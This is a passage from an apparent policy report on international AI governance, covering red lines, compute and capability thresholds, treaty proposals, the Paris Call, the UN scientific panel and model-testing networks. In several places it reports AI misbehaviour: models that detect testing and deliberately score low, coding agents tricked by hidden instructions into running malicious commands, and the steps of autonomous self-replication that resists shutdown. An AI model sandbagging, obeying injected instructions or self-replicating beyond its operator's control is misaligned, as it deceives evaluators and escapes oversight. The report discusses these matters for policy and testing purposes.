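The campaign reports that its six workshops in five countries repeatedly identified the same six areas of danger: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children. This is some evidence of common ground, though people who attend a workshop on red lines probably favour them already. Agreement on these areas also settles little about what the rules should say. One suggested line on cyberattacks would cover AI that finds and exploits software flaws so fast that it "systematically outpaces defensive patching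 cycles". Whether a model crosses that line depends on how quickly other people repair their software, so a lawful model could become unlawful if repairs slowed down.

By early December 2026, governments had not concluded the agreement that the call asked for.

### Defining self-replication

Two published versions of a ban on autonomous self-replication already differ, even though this looks like one of the easier lines to draw because hardly anybody wants software that spreads by itself. The Global Call's example covers systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". In 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists said in a statement issued in Beijing that no system should "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", as Silicon UK reported.

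If an engineer approves a copy and the system then makes it without help, this meets the Global Call's condition but not the Beijing one, which also requires human assistance. The Beijing version forbids even small self-improvements made without both approval and assistance. The Global Call's example covers only significant improvements and gives no measure of significance.

Both versions forbid the ability to replicate, which depends on a system's surroundings as well as on the model. Any AI agent that can type commands could easily copy its own weights if it could reach them, but most cannot, because the weights sit on the developer's servers. An enforceable definition would therefore have to list the steps that make replication dangerous. For example, it might define replication as a system obtaining its weights, acquiring computing power outside its operator's control, installing a working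 copy there and keeping it running after somebody tries to stop it. Under such a definition, an agent would still be allowed to start extra instances of itself to split up a job, as long as the operator could shut them all down.

The rule has to specify whose authorisation counts, because a criminal who releases an AI worm has explicitly authorised it. It could require permission from the owner of every computer on which a copy runs. Negotiators would also have to decide whether a loose instruction, such as "use whatever resources the job requires", amounts to explicit permission.

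Someone must then set a pass mark. If a model completes all the steps in 2 percent of its test runs, a single run will probably fail, but the chance of at least one success in 100 independent runs is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent. A model in wide use may run millions of times a day, so 2 percent is far too high. Testing cannot show that the rate is zero. If a model fails all 300 of its test runs, the tester can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the true success rate is below about 1 percent. Lowering that bound to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 runs without a success.

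The resulting rule might bar developers from releasing any model that completes the listed steps in more than one run in a thousand when tested with its safeguards off and a standard set of tools. Testers could apply this rule, but it is a capability threshold with a ban attached, and it has lost much of the simplicity that makes a red line attractive to politicians.

A ban on AI impersonation needs less engineering, but its wording also matters. The Global Call's example concerns systems that let users believe they are dealing with a human. Other versions forbid imitating a particular person. A chatbot that identifies itself as a machine and then speaks in a politician's cloned voice would comply with the first ban but break the second. The person talking to the system is usually the one who has to detect a violation, and they may not notice it until they have sent money, or at all.

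### Compute thresholds

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform while training a model. A developer can estimate it in advance by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days and 10^26 in about 290 days.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The model's provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. American rules have mostly used a threshold of 10^26. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report on models above that threshold, and California's 2025 frontier AI law and New York's RAISE Act use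 the same one. California applies its strictest requirements only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Compute appeals to lawmakers because companies know how much they will use before they start training, and its use leaves records at the data centre. More compute has also tended to produce more capable models.

The weakness is that developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of *r* every year, one that first took 10^26 operations takes 10^26 / *r*^*t* after *t* years. The table shows the result for two rates.

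| Years later | Falls 3-fold a year | Falls 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

Matching a model that only just crossed the American threshold will almost immediately take less compute than that threshold. It will take less than the European threshold after about 2.1 years at the 3-fold rate, or about 1.3 years at the 6-fold rate. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved roughly every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Halving every eight months is a reduction of about 2.8-fold a year, close to the slower rate.

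These figures are based on the assumption that a model becomes dangerous once it reaches a fixed level of capability. If the danger instead comes from being ahead of everyone else's defences, a model that matches the frontier of two years ago matters less, because banks and hospitals have had two years to adapt. But defences against an engineered pathogen improve much more slowly than software, so a fixed level of capability is probably the better measure of biological risk.

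No single threshold tracks both the most advanced models and the most dangerous abilities for long. A fixed threshold also covers more companies as chips become cheaper, including companies whose models are ordinary by then. Lowering the threshold to keep up with better methods brings in still more companies, while raising it to concentrate on the leaders leaves older capabilities unexamined.

Developers can add capability in ways that a count of the compute used in the original training run misses. They can train a small model on the answers of a large one, continue to train a finished model on specialised tasks, or let a model use more compute on each answer after release. A rule can include the first two if it defines training compute broadly, but compute spent on answers falls outside any training threshold.

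### Capability thresholds

Under a capability threshold, the duty depends on what a model can do, so the threshold still works if training becomes cheaper. At the 2024 Seoul summit, leading developers promised to set levels at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. OpenAI's policy, which the Global Call's organisers cite as a precedent, requires the company to stop further development above a critical level of cyber capability until it has specified adequate safeguards.

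The Global Call's organisers accept that somebody would have to harmonise and strengthen the companies' levels. If one developer counts a model as dangerous when it helps a novice complete a laboratory procedure, and another only when it helps an expert, the same model could fail at the first company and pass at the second. An international threshold would need a common test, a common baseline, such as novices who have only a search engine, and a common margin above that baseline.

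Rules based on capability would take effect later than rules based on compute, because a developer can measure capability only after training at least part of a model. By then the weights exist, and a thief could steal them or an employee could misuse them, even if the developer never releases the model. Tests at several points during training reduce this problem but do not remove it.

Scores also depend on how hard the tester tries. A model may fail a task when asked once and succeed when a specialist gives it better tools and a week of attempts, so developers have a reason to stop at the weaker test. A compute count is a cruder measure, but it is much harder to lower by making less effort.

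The two kinds of threshold therefore work better together. Compute can determine who has to run the tests, since everybody knows the figure before training starts, and the results can determine what duties follow. The compute threshold would still have to fall by about a factor of three a year, at the slower rate above, or models that need testing would fall below it.

### Treaties that would cap or halt training

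Some proposals would ban training runs above a compute threshold. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban would start at a tenth of the compute at which the EU only imposes extra duties. People could keep using existing AI systems, and the limits would last until development could continue without the risk of catastrophe.

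If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold each year, a capability that once took 10^26 operations comes within the 10^24 limit after about 4.2 years. If it falls 6-fold, this takes about 2.6 years. For this reason, the MIRI draft also prohibits research that would advance AI towards superintelligence, including work on more efficient training. This closes a gap in the limit, but many people will find it the hardest part to accept. States can count large clusters of chips, but a few researchers can develop better algorithms on modest hardware, so a state that bans this work has to police what scientists study and publish.

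A second objection concerns incentives. The payoffs described above for a race between the United States and China apply fully here, because the leader gives up more by halting at the frontier than under any other guardrail. Supporters can answer that capping both sides would preserve their relative positions, but this holds only if each can detect cheating in time, which is why the draft relies heavily on tracking chips. The draft concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

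People who doubt that superintelligence is near, or that it would be so dangerous, object that the treaty gives up medical and scientific gains from better models to protect against a speculative harm. The halt may also be hard to end, because if the parties must first agree that development has become safe, any state that benefits from the pause could refuse.

A conditional treaty is meant to avoid halting AI development before a danger appears. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals made since 2023 and recommended a compute threshold above which developers would face audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of AI security institutes would oversee the audits. Developers whose models passed could continue, but the network could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable.

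This should be easier to sign than a ceiling, since a government that expects its companies to pass the tests gives up little. But the dispute would then be over whether a system poses an unacceptable risk. An institute would need strong evidence to stop a leading company's most valuable project, and the tests may give only mixed results. The institute would also have the kind of authority over American companies that the White House has refused to accept from an international body.

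Governments could at least agree in advance on what would trigger a slowdown. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, suggests that the United States propose to China a joint definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI that would lead both countries to slow down. Neither side can tailor the definition to a particular rival now, because neither yet knows whose model will meet it first. The proposal leaves open who would confirm that a model meets the definition.

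### Graded levels or fixed lines

Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a foreign policy think tank in Beijing, thinks graded risk levels suit AI better than fixed red lines. A graded scheme sorts systems or situations by danger and sets a stronger response for each higher level. At the lowest level, two governments might only exchange information. Higher levels could require joint testing, then consultation before a release, and finally a halt.

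Levels have advantages over a fixed line for a technology that changes quickly. A fixed line gives no guidance about a model that comes close to it, and once a model crosses it, governments must choose between a drastic response and none. Levels allow a small response to weak evidence. They also let governments start cooperating without first agreeing on what to ban permanently.

Sorting models into levels has a weakness that the economist Thomas Schelling identified in limits on nuclear weapons. A complete ban on using them is easier to keep than a limit on their number or size, because everyone can see when somebody breaks a ban, while any other limit invites small exceptions. With AI, a government that wants to protect its own company can argue that a model belongs one level lower. After several such arguments, a system may be used more widely than anyone would have allowed at the start.

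In practice the two approaches overlap. A graded scheme whose highest level is a prohibition contains a red line, and the EU's AI Act already puts a short list of banned applications above its other categories. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing supports building a hierarchy of risks as a first subject for American and Chinese experts, and also wants the two countries to define and recognise each other's red lines for national security. Another Chinese expert, whose views the newsletter aisafetychina summarised, would limit the talks to high-risk matters such as cyberattacks and loss of control, with red lines only on nuclear command.

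Some American analysts also put red lines late in the process. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular exchanges on how each side assesses models, and would leave red lines and limits on release until these exchanges have restored some trust. This order makes sense for limits on frontier models, where misjudging the other side could do serious harm. It makes less sense for a ban that each government would want to keep anyway, such as one on AI help with biological weapons, because agreeing on the ban might itself build trust.

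### The Paris Call

The most recent text to bring governments and AI companies together contains almost none of these limits. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, hosted a meeting on 9 November 2026 that ended with the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Some reports call it the Paris Call for AI Security, others use "AI Safety"; the French title has only the word *sécurité*, which covers both. The signatories made commitments in three areas, which Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives in full:

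- **Evaluation.** Governments, researchers and developers will set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including misuse for cyberattacks or weapons and loss of control. They will publish findings that are not sensitive in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.
- **Responsibility.** Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and build mechanisms to shut models down, including during training and internal use. Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, also when it crosses borders.
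- **Alerts.** All of them will share information on serious incidents, and they will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Governments will offer confidential channels to whistleblowers.

Nearly all of these are procedural duties. The text bans no use or behaviour and sets no threshold, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, also noted the lack of shared risk limits. It contains no deadlines or penalties. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or system of sanctions in the French presidency's communiqué about the meeting. CeSIA, which helps run the Global Call, complained that the declaration lacks force.

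Several promises are also limited. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which lets each company judge when that is. The signatories promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, so this promise is worth most in countries whose authorities have done so. The shutdown commitment is firmer, because an outside evaluator could ask to see the mechanism work, but it covers only operations within the developer's control. That excludes models whose weights the developer has published, for which developers only acknowledge the risk that people will remove the safeguards.

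The Paris text is milder than an earlier appeal. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). France did not sign that appeal, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. The Paris text cites a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", apparently the same appeal, among the efforts it builds on, but does not repeat the call for an oversight body. In exchange for the milder wording, Macron gained the signatures of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, and a developer's promise can change its conduct without legislation.

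Sources differ on how many governments are behind the text. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's copy, from a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also omits the Japanese company Sakana AI, reducing the number of companies from ten to nine. The French and Dutch copies include verification in the list of urgent priorities, but the Canadian copy does not.

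On 23 November Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government, twice the number on the Dutch list. The call remains open to new endorsements, so he may have been counting later signatories. Neither the United States nor China signed in November, although Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, took part in the meeting. Google and Meta, two of the largest American developers, did not sign either, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

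## Shared scientific assessment and model testing

The governments and companies behind the Paris Call promised to collect their findings on frontier models in a public repository. Those findings could come from scientific panels or from testing bodies, which do different work. A scientific panel reads existing research and reports what experts know, where they disagree and what nobody has studied. It might conclude that AI is lowering the skill a person needs to make a pathogen. A testing body gives one model a set of tasks and scores the answers. It might find that a company's newest model beats trained virologists on a set test.

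AI rules depend on shared scientific assessment and model testing, because governments are unlikely to ban a behaviour if they disagree about whether it is dangerous, and they need a common test to apply a capability threshold. Neither activity is itself regulation, though. A government need not act on a panel's conclusion, and a test result alone does not stop a release. The British and American institutes test models under voluntary agreements.

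### The UN panel and its members

The UN General Assembly set the mandate of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could affect their impartiality. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not serve.

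Guterres chose his nominees from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office, the Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported. Their appointment in February 2026 was more contentious than the panel's founding. The United States requested a recorded vote, and the Assembly approved the list 117 to 2, with only Paraguay also voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it believed the Russian member had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Britain urged the members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the procedure.

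The limit of two members per country matters because so few countries build advanced AI. The panel's first report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), counts 107 notable AI models from 2025, 94 of them from American and Chinese institutions. The United States and China have 4 of the panel's 40 seats. If seats were in proportion to output, more members would come from the countries that build advanced AI, but most governments would have less reason to trust the panel.

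The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The members elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines, who both support the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Members must disclose their interests and are free to hold opinions, but a sceptical government could cite the co-chairs' support for the call against a report that emphasises risk.

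The panel may publish one summary report a year, along with shorter briefs on particular subjects, all of which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Its members can report, for example, that developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, but they are not supposed to tell governments to license developers. UNRIC's *AI explained*, a UN information page, describes the role as "scientific rather than regulatory". This limit is hard to keep in practice. The first report includes the sentence "Legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems" and describes a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for talks between developers, governments and scientists.

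### The panel's first report

The members wrote the report in the three months after their first meeting in March 2026 and published it on 1 July. The United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

The panel's main finding on safety is that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. Pharmaceutical and aircraft companies face independent assessment by standard procedures, but AI companies largely design their own safety evaluations, and government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Tests also become less useful as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, the best models rose from 36 percent correct in 2023 to about 95 percent, so the test now barely distinguishes between strong models. Models may have memorised the answers during training. Some can detect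 when they are being tested and could deliberately score low on a dangerous skill.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, are even harder to evaluate, because evaluators have to judge what an agent does with its tools and surroundings as well as what it answers. In one set of experiments that the panel cites, attackers hid instructions in documents and code that AI coding agents read, tricking them into running malicious commands in up to 84 percent of attempts. The panel concludes that institutions set up to oversee static models are not suited to systems that act in the world.

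The report also covers AI's benefits, which the panel finds depend on local conditions. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease, and it prevented blindness because a network of clinics was already there to treat the patients.

The panel concludes that governments face an "evidence dilemma". They need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but by the time it exists it may be too late. Supporters of early rules will find this useful, but a government that acts early may be guessing about the remedy as well as the danger. The panel counted over 40 types of governance instrument and found that they rarely include measurement of their real-world effects.

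The panel's assessment has large gaps, for example on biological weapons. The panel reports studies in which AI progressively lowers the expertise needed to develop these weapons, but lists misuse by private groups among the subjects on which it cannot draw confident conclusions. It does not cover state weapons programmes because its mandate excludes military AI.

The report has weaknesses, perhaps because it was written in three months. According to the executive summary, over 60 percent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. In the body, the figure is roughly 60 percent, the starting year is 1940, and the claim covers only the United States. The text represents a broad consensus, and members need not endorse every point, but readers cannot see who disagreed about what. Publishing procedures, as Britain requested, would help with this.

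### The International AI Safety Report

Before the UN created its panel, governments at the 2023 AI summit in Bletchley, England, had commissioned a series of international reports on the science of AI. Over 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026).

| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | A resolution of the UN General Assembly | The nations at the Bletchley summit |
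| Writers | 40 appointed members | Independent experts under a chair, Bengio |
| Role of governments | Appoint the members and hear from the co-chairs up to twice a year | 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one adviser |
| Subject | All non-military AI, including jobs, languages and children's rights | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI |
| Final say on the text | The members | The experts |

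The two assessments overlap more than the table suggests. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, and the UN panel cites the Safety Report on the evidence dilemma and on the gap between what companies and outsiders know. When both reach the same conclusion, it should not count as two independent findings. The UN panel is broader and is backed by a General Assembly vote, which matters to governments that had no adviser on the Safety Report, but it adds less on the most advanced models.

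### The comparison with the climate panel

People who want a scientific panel on AI usually have the IPCC in mind. Since 1990 the IPCC has given governments a common account of climate science in six full assessments. This was possible partly because climate science has a settled method, open data and a subject that changes slowly.

A method is settled when researchers agree on what to measure, even if the answers are uncertain. Climate scientists still debate how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause, but temperature readings from Nairobi and Oslo are comparable. AI researchers have no such common unit for dangerous capabilities, and the panel found no evaluation standards that are comparable across jurisdictions. Methods are more settled for AI's economic effects, which researchers can study with ordinary employment statistics. The panel cites relative employment declines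 of roughly 15 percent among young American workers in exposed jobs and almost no effect in Danish data. The two countries' institutions may well explain the difference.

The developer of a frontier model usually holds the most important evidence about it, whereas anyone can download temperature records and check an IPCC claim. Models with published weights are an exception, because any laboratory can run them. The UN panel synthesises existing research, so it has little to assess when a company publishes little.

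The premise of slow change fails most clearly for AI. The amount of carbon dioxide in the air rises by less than one percent a year, whereas the panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks become 3.3 to 8 times as long in a year, and 35 to 70 percent longer in the three months the panel took to write its report.

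Laws could open up more data, and researchers could agree on better methods, but a yearly report will always lag behind frontier capabilities. The thematic briefs the panel plans should help, but the panel is probably most useful on slower-moving questions, such as which governance instruments work or how AI affects employment. Testers should judge whether a company's next model is safe to release.

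Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, while the members of the UN's AI panel decide on their own text. This saves time and protects the panel's findings from governments that want to soften them. But no government has committed itself to any sentence in the report, and the United States has voted against the panel.

### The network of AI security institutes

The IPCC relies on measurements from weather services, satellites and universities rather than collecting its own. The nearest equivalent to these sources for frontier AI is a group of young government institutes. Nine countries and the EU have linked theirs since November 2024 in what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the countries as Australia, Canada,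 France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The group was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until members met in San Diego in 2025, when they dropped "safety" from the name and made Britain coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the first joint test. In October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams ran Llama-3.1 405B on public tests of school mathematics, reading comprehension and performance in fourteen languages. The model's weights were open, so each team could run it without special access. The teams wanted to learn how to test together, and knew that the mathematics and reading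 comprehension tests were too easy to reveal anything new about the model.

| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K), percent correct | 89.9 at first, 96.2 after correction | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0), score out of 100 | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On the mathematics test, the Singaporean score was at first 6.5 points below the American one, a difference of more than 80 of the test's roughly 1,300 problems. All three teams had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the Americans and Singaporeans had used the same examples. By comparing code and reading the transcripts together, the teams traced the gap to two technical settings. The first was the limit on the length of the model's answers, which can cut off an answer before the solution if it is too low. The second was how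 a program extracts the final answer, since it can mark correct work as wrong if it searches the wrong part of the text. Once the teams had dealt with both settings, the scores nearly agreed.

The gap on the reading test had a different cause, the instructions each team gave the model. Some of the test's questions cannot be answered from the text, to check whether a model invents an answer. The British and Singaporean teams gave basic instructions, while the Americans asked the model to reason first and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The American score was 9.4 points above the British one, more than twenty times the margin of error that either team reported. Those margins evidently did not include the effect of the testers' choices.

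These choices could decide a legal case. If a rule imposed extra duties on models scoring above 80, the American team would have placed Llama above the line and the other two below it. Neither side made a mistake. The American team measured what a skilled person can get out of the model, while the other two measured what it does with ordinary instructions. For a dangerous capability, the higher figure is usually more relevant, since an attacker will also look for the best instructions.

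The pilot is good evidence that institutes can reconcile their results when they share code and transcripts, but weaker evidence that they could do so with a company's unreleased model and a test on pathogens, which governments would be much more reluctant to share.

The later exercises dealt more directly with safety. The model in the pilot had done best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. In the second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain, the institutes tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third, published in July 2025, tested agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The European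 Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the EU's AI Office was one of three members to run the cybersecurity tests. The office is an unusual tester because it also helps to enforce the EU's AI Act.

The members have turned these lessons into guidance. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists points of agreement, such as stating a test's purpose in advance, reporting uncertainty, and describing methods well enough for others to repeat the work. Members had not settled how much information evaluators should share, or how to test a whole system, including its tools and users, rather than the model alone. Their first full guidance document, completed for a meeting in Seoul in 2026, covers how to make evaluations comparable and how to draw out a model's abilities, both of which had gone wrong in the pilot.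 The guidance is voluntary and meant for outside evaluators, and it does not oblige developers to give them access.

### Accascina's case for a UN testing unit

Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, argued in July 2026 that the UN should examine models where companies build them. In his view, nearly all of its work on AI concerns the "demand side", monitoring the effects of AI built elsewhere and steering it towards good uses. The UN has no technical staff on the "supply side", where companies train, evaluate and release frontier models, and no arrangement for evaluating training runs.

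Accascina thinks delay is harmful because other arrangements are already becoming entrenched. He points out that two weeks after the American order against Anthropic took the company's most capable model offline, the Commerce Department let about a hundred institutions, all of them American, use it again. Britain and the United States can already test leading models, and he asks why the other 191 UN members should go without the same assurance. He suggests companies might cooperate because a multilateral test would give them a credential recognized beyond the United States and Britain and spare them a separate deal with each country.

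He proposes that the UN set up a small permanent evaluation unit as part of UN80, its current reform programme, using resources it already has, such as its International Computing Centre. The UN would then invite companies to extend their voluntary agreements with the British and American institutes to cover the unit.

Accascina concedes that the United States and China show little interest in a UN unit for frontier AI, but points out that an international nuclear agency looked just as unlikely in 1953, four years before the IAEA began work. The precedent is weaker than he suggests. The IAEA was founded quickly, but its inspection powers grew over decades. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty also requires inspections mainly of countries without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept them voluntarily. Such a unit would have to start with the leading powers, which the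 nuclear system largely exempts.

The ITU, a UN agency, is already closer to the supply side than Accascina allows. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the ITU's adoption in March 2025 of a standard for testing foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build their products. The state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology is leading the effort to turn the standard into a testing system. China does not belong to the network of institutes, so two sets of tests could develop with different ideas of what counts as safe. The standard also doesn't give anyone access to the models to be tested.

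### Access, secrecy and staff

Access is the hardest obstacle for Accascina's unit. Companies have reasons to cooperate with the American government, which can restrict their sales and buy their products, but the UN has no such leverage. Washington could also forbid companies from cooperating with the unit, and another order against foreign users would exclude most of a UN unit's staff. An American diplomat said of the UN panel, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies". Some of the most informative methods, such as checking a model's internal activity for signs of deception, also require access to the model's internals, which companies guard closely.

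Secrecy would be a problem even if companies cooperated. A good test of biological knowledge contains questions that would help a weapon-maker, and a leaked test loses its value because future models may train on it. The Canadian institute recommends that evaluators describe their aims and methods openly but withhold such material. A national institute can vet its staff, but a UN unit would answer to 193 governments, some of which would want access to the questions. Ukraine's protest shows that members can distrust an expert's state connections even on a panel that works from published research. If the unit published only its scores, outsiders could not repeat the tests, and the network regards such repetition as a basis for confidence in results.

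It is also unclear who would do the work. The panel reports that most governments, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to keep up with AI, and realistic tests for agents cost far more to build than question-and-answer tests. The UN has committed little. Under the founding resolution, the Secretary-General is to support the panel within existing resources, and the rest comes from donors, so far Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Three people at the United Nations University helped to edit and draft the first report. The UN's computing centre could provide machines, but not specialists who know how to draw out a model's abilities.

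These objections are much weaker against testing models that are already public, especially open-weight models such as the Chinese Qwen and DeepSeek families, than against testing models before release. The French institute advises evaluators with limited means to ask first which decision a test would inform. No UN body decides whether a company may release a model, but health and education ministries decide every year whether to use one. Many serve people whose languages developers have neglected. The panel reports that models give unsafe answers more readily in such languages, and describes a machine translation into Tigrinya, which millions of people in Eritrea and Ethiopia speak, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A UN unit could look for such errors without a company's permission or any secret material. It would still be working on the receiving side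 of AI, which Accascina wants the UN to move beyond, but a hospital in Asmara could use the results immediately.

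## Checking that the rules are kept

A testing body can examine only the models it knows about. If a rule requires an outside assessment of every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a developer can break it by training such a model in secret, and better tests would not reveal this. Checking compliance therefore requires monitoring what companies and states do as well as testing their models.

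Verification means gathering evidence, beyond a party's own word, that the party is keeping a rule. In general, the more intrusive the evidence is to gather, the less room it leaves for deception.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own report | What the company claims, on the record | Whether the claim is true |
| Third-party audit | Whether the company's records support its claims | Anything the company keeps from the auditor |
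| On-site inspection | Which chips are in a building that day, and whether anyone has tampered with them | What happens before and after the visit, or at another address |
| Continuous technical monitoring | What changes between visits, and how hard the chips are working | What happens at sites without monitors; often also the purpose of a computation |

By this definition, a company's report gives auditors and inspectors a claim to test but is not itself verification. For example, an auditor who finds that a model was not checked for biological risks can show that the report was false only if the company said it had made that check.

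An auditor can ask for the records behind a claim and might find, for example, that the company tested an earlier version of the model than the one it released. But the company often chooses the auditor and decides which files the auditor sees. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators with access like an employee's. They would have a better chance of noticing a problem, but could still miss one, because few employees of a large company know about everything it trains.

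Inspectors can check the chips in a building against a list, but only on the day they visit. The IAEA increasingly uses round-the-clock surveillance equipment to monitor nuclear sites between visits. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), cites this practice as a precedent for monitoring AI data centres.

### Company reports under the Hiroshima framework

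The G7 started its Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 and adopted a code of conduct that recommends eleven actions to developers of advanced AI. At the G7's request, the OECD built a reporting framework for the code and launched it in February 2025. Organisations that choose to take part answer questions about how they find risks, secure their systems and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers.

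The OECD received 25 reports in 2025. It simplified the questionnaire in May 2026 and had received 31 more reports by September, according to its *Inside AI risk management*. Its public list showed 35 for 2026 by the end of November. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and a Korean preparatory school reported in both years, and the operator of the Paris metro joined in 2026. Mistral AI, which signed the Paris Call, reported in neither year, and neither did any Chinese organisation. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of how much frontier development the framework covers.

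The OECD (2025) assessed the early reports fairly positively, finding that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate risks, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. *Shaping trustworthy AI*, the OECD's summary of the first 19 reports, also noted that companies disclosed their training data inconsistently and that only some used outside auditors.

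An independent review was more critical. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, surveyed 110 people in the field and interviewed some of those involved. They thought the exercise had helped companies to organise their own risk management, but found most answers too general to verify:

- Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were trying out.
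- Companies described their safety tests but rarely gave error rates or scores.
- The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and some covered specific models while others covered a whole company.
- Some developers under heavy public scrutiny gave less detail than they could have and linked to their own documents, which they can change later.

Bogen and colleagues attribute part of this to the questions, many of which only asked whether an organisation did something. The new version combines tick-boxes with written answers, so readers can at least count practices. OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (December 2026) reports that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents, and that 20 of these describe specific practices for identifying their agents' risks. Only eight assess an agent together with the tools, data and other systems it can access.

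These are still the companies' own statements, which the OECD does not review or verify, and it warns that participation does not certify compliance with the code. The unflattering answers are probably the most reliable, since a company has little reason to hide a good practice. Six organisations with agents describe no specific way of finding the risks, and most of them probably have none. The 20 that describe one may or may not follow it.

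Bogen and colleagues recommend that reports mark which parts outsiders have audited, who audited them, when, and what the auditors found. This would add some third-party evidence to the framework without creating a new institution. But the framework is voluntary, so a company that failed an audit could leave.

### Chips, data centres, training runs and test results

The evidence inspectors need depends on the rule. They can check compliance with a duty to test models before release by reviewing the test results. To check compliance with a limit on training, they also need information about chips, data centres and training runs.

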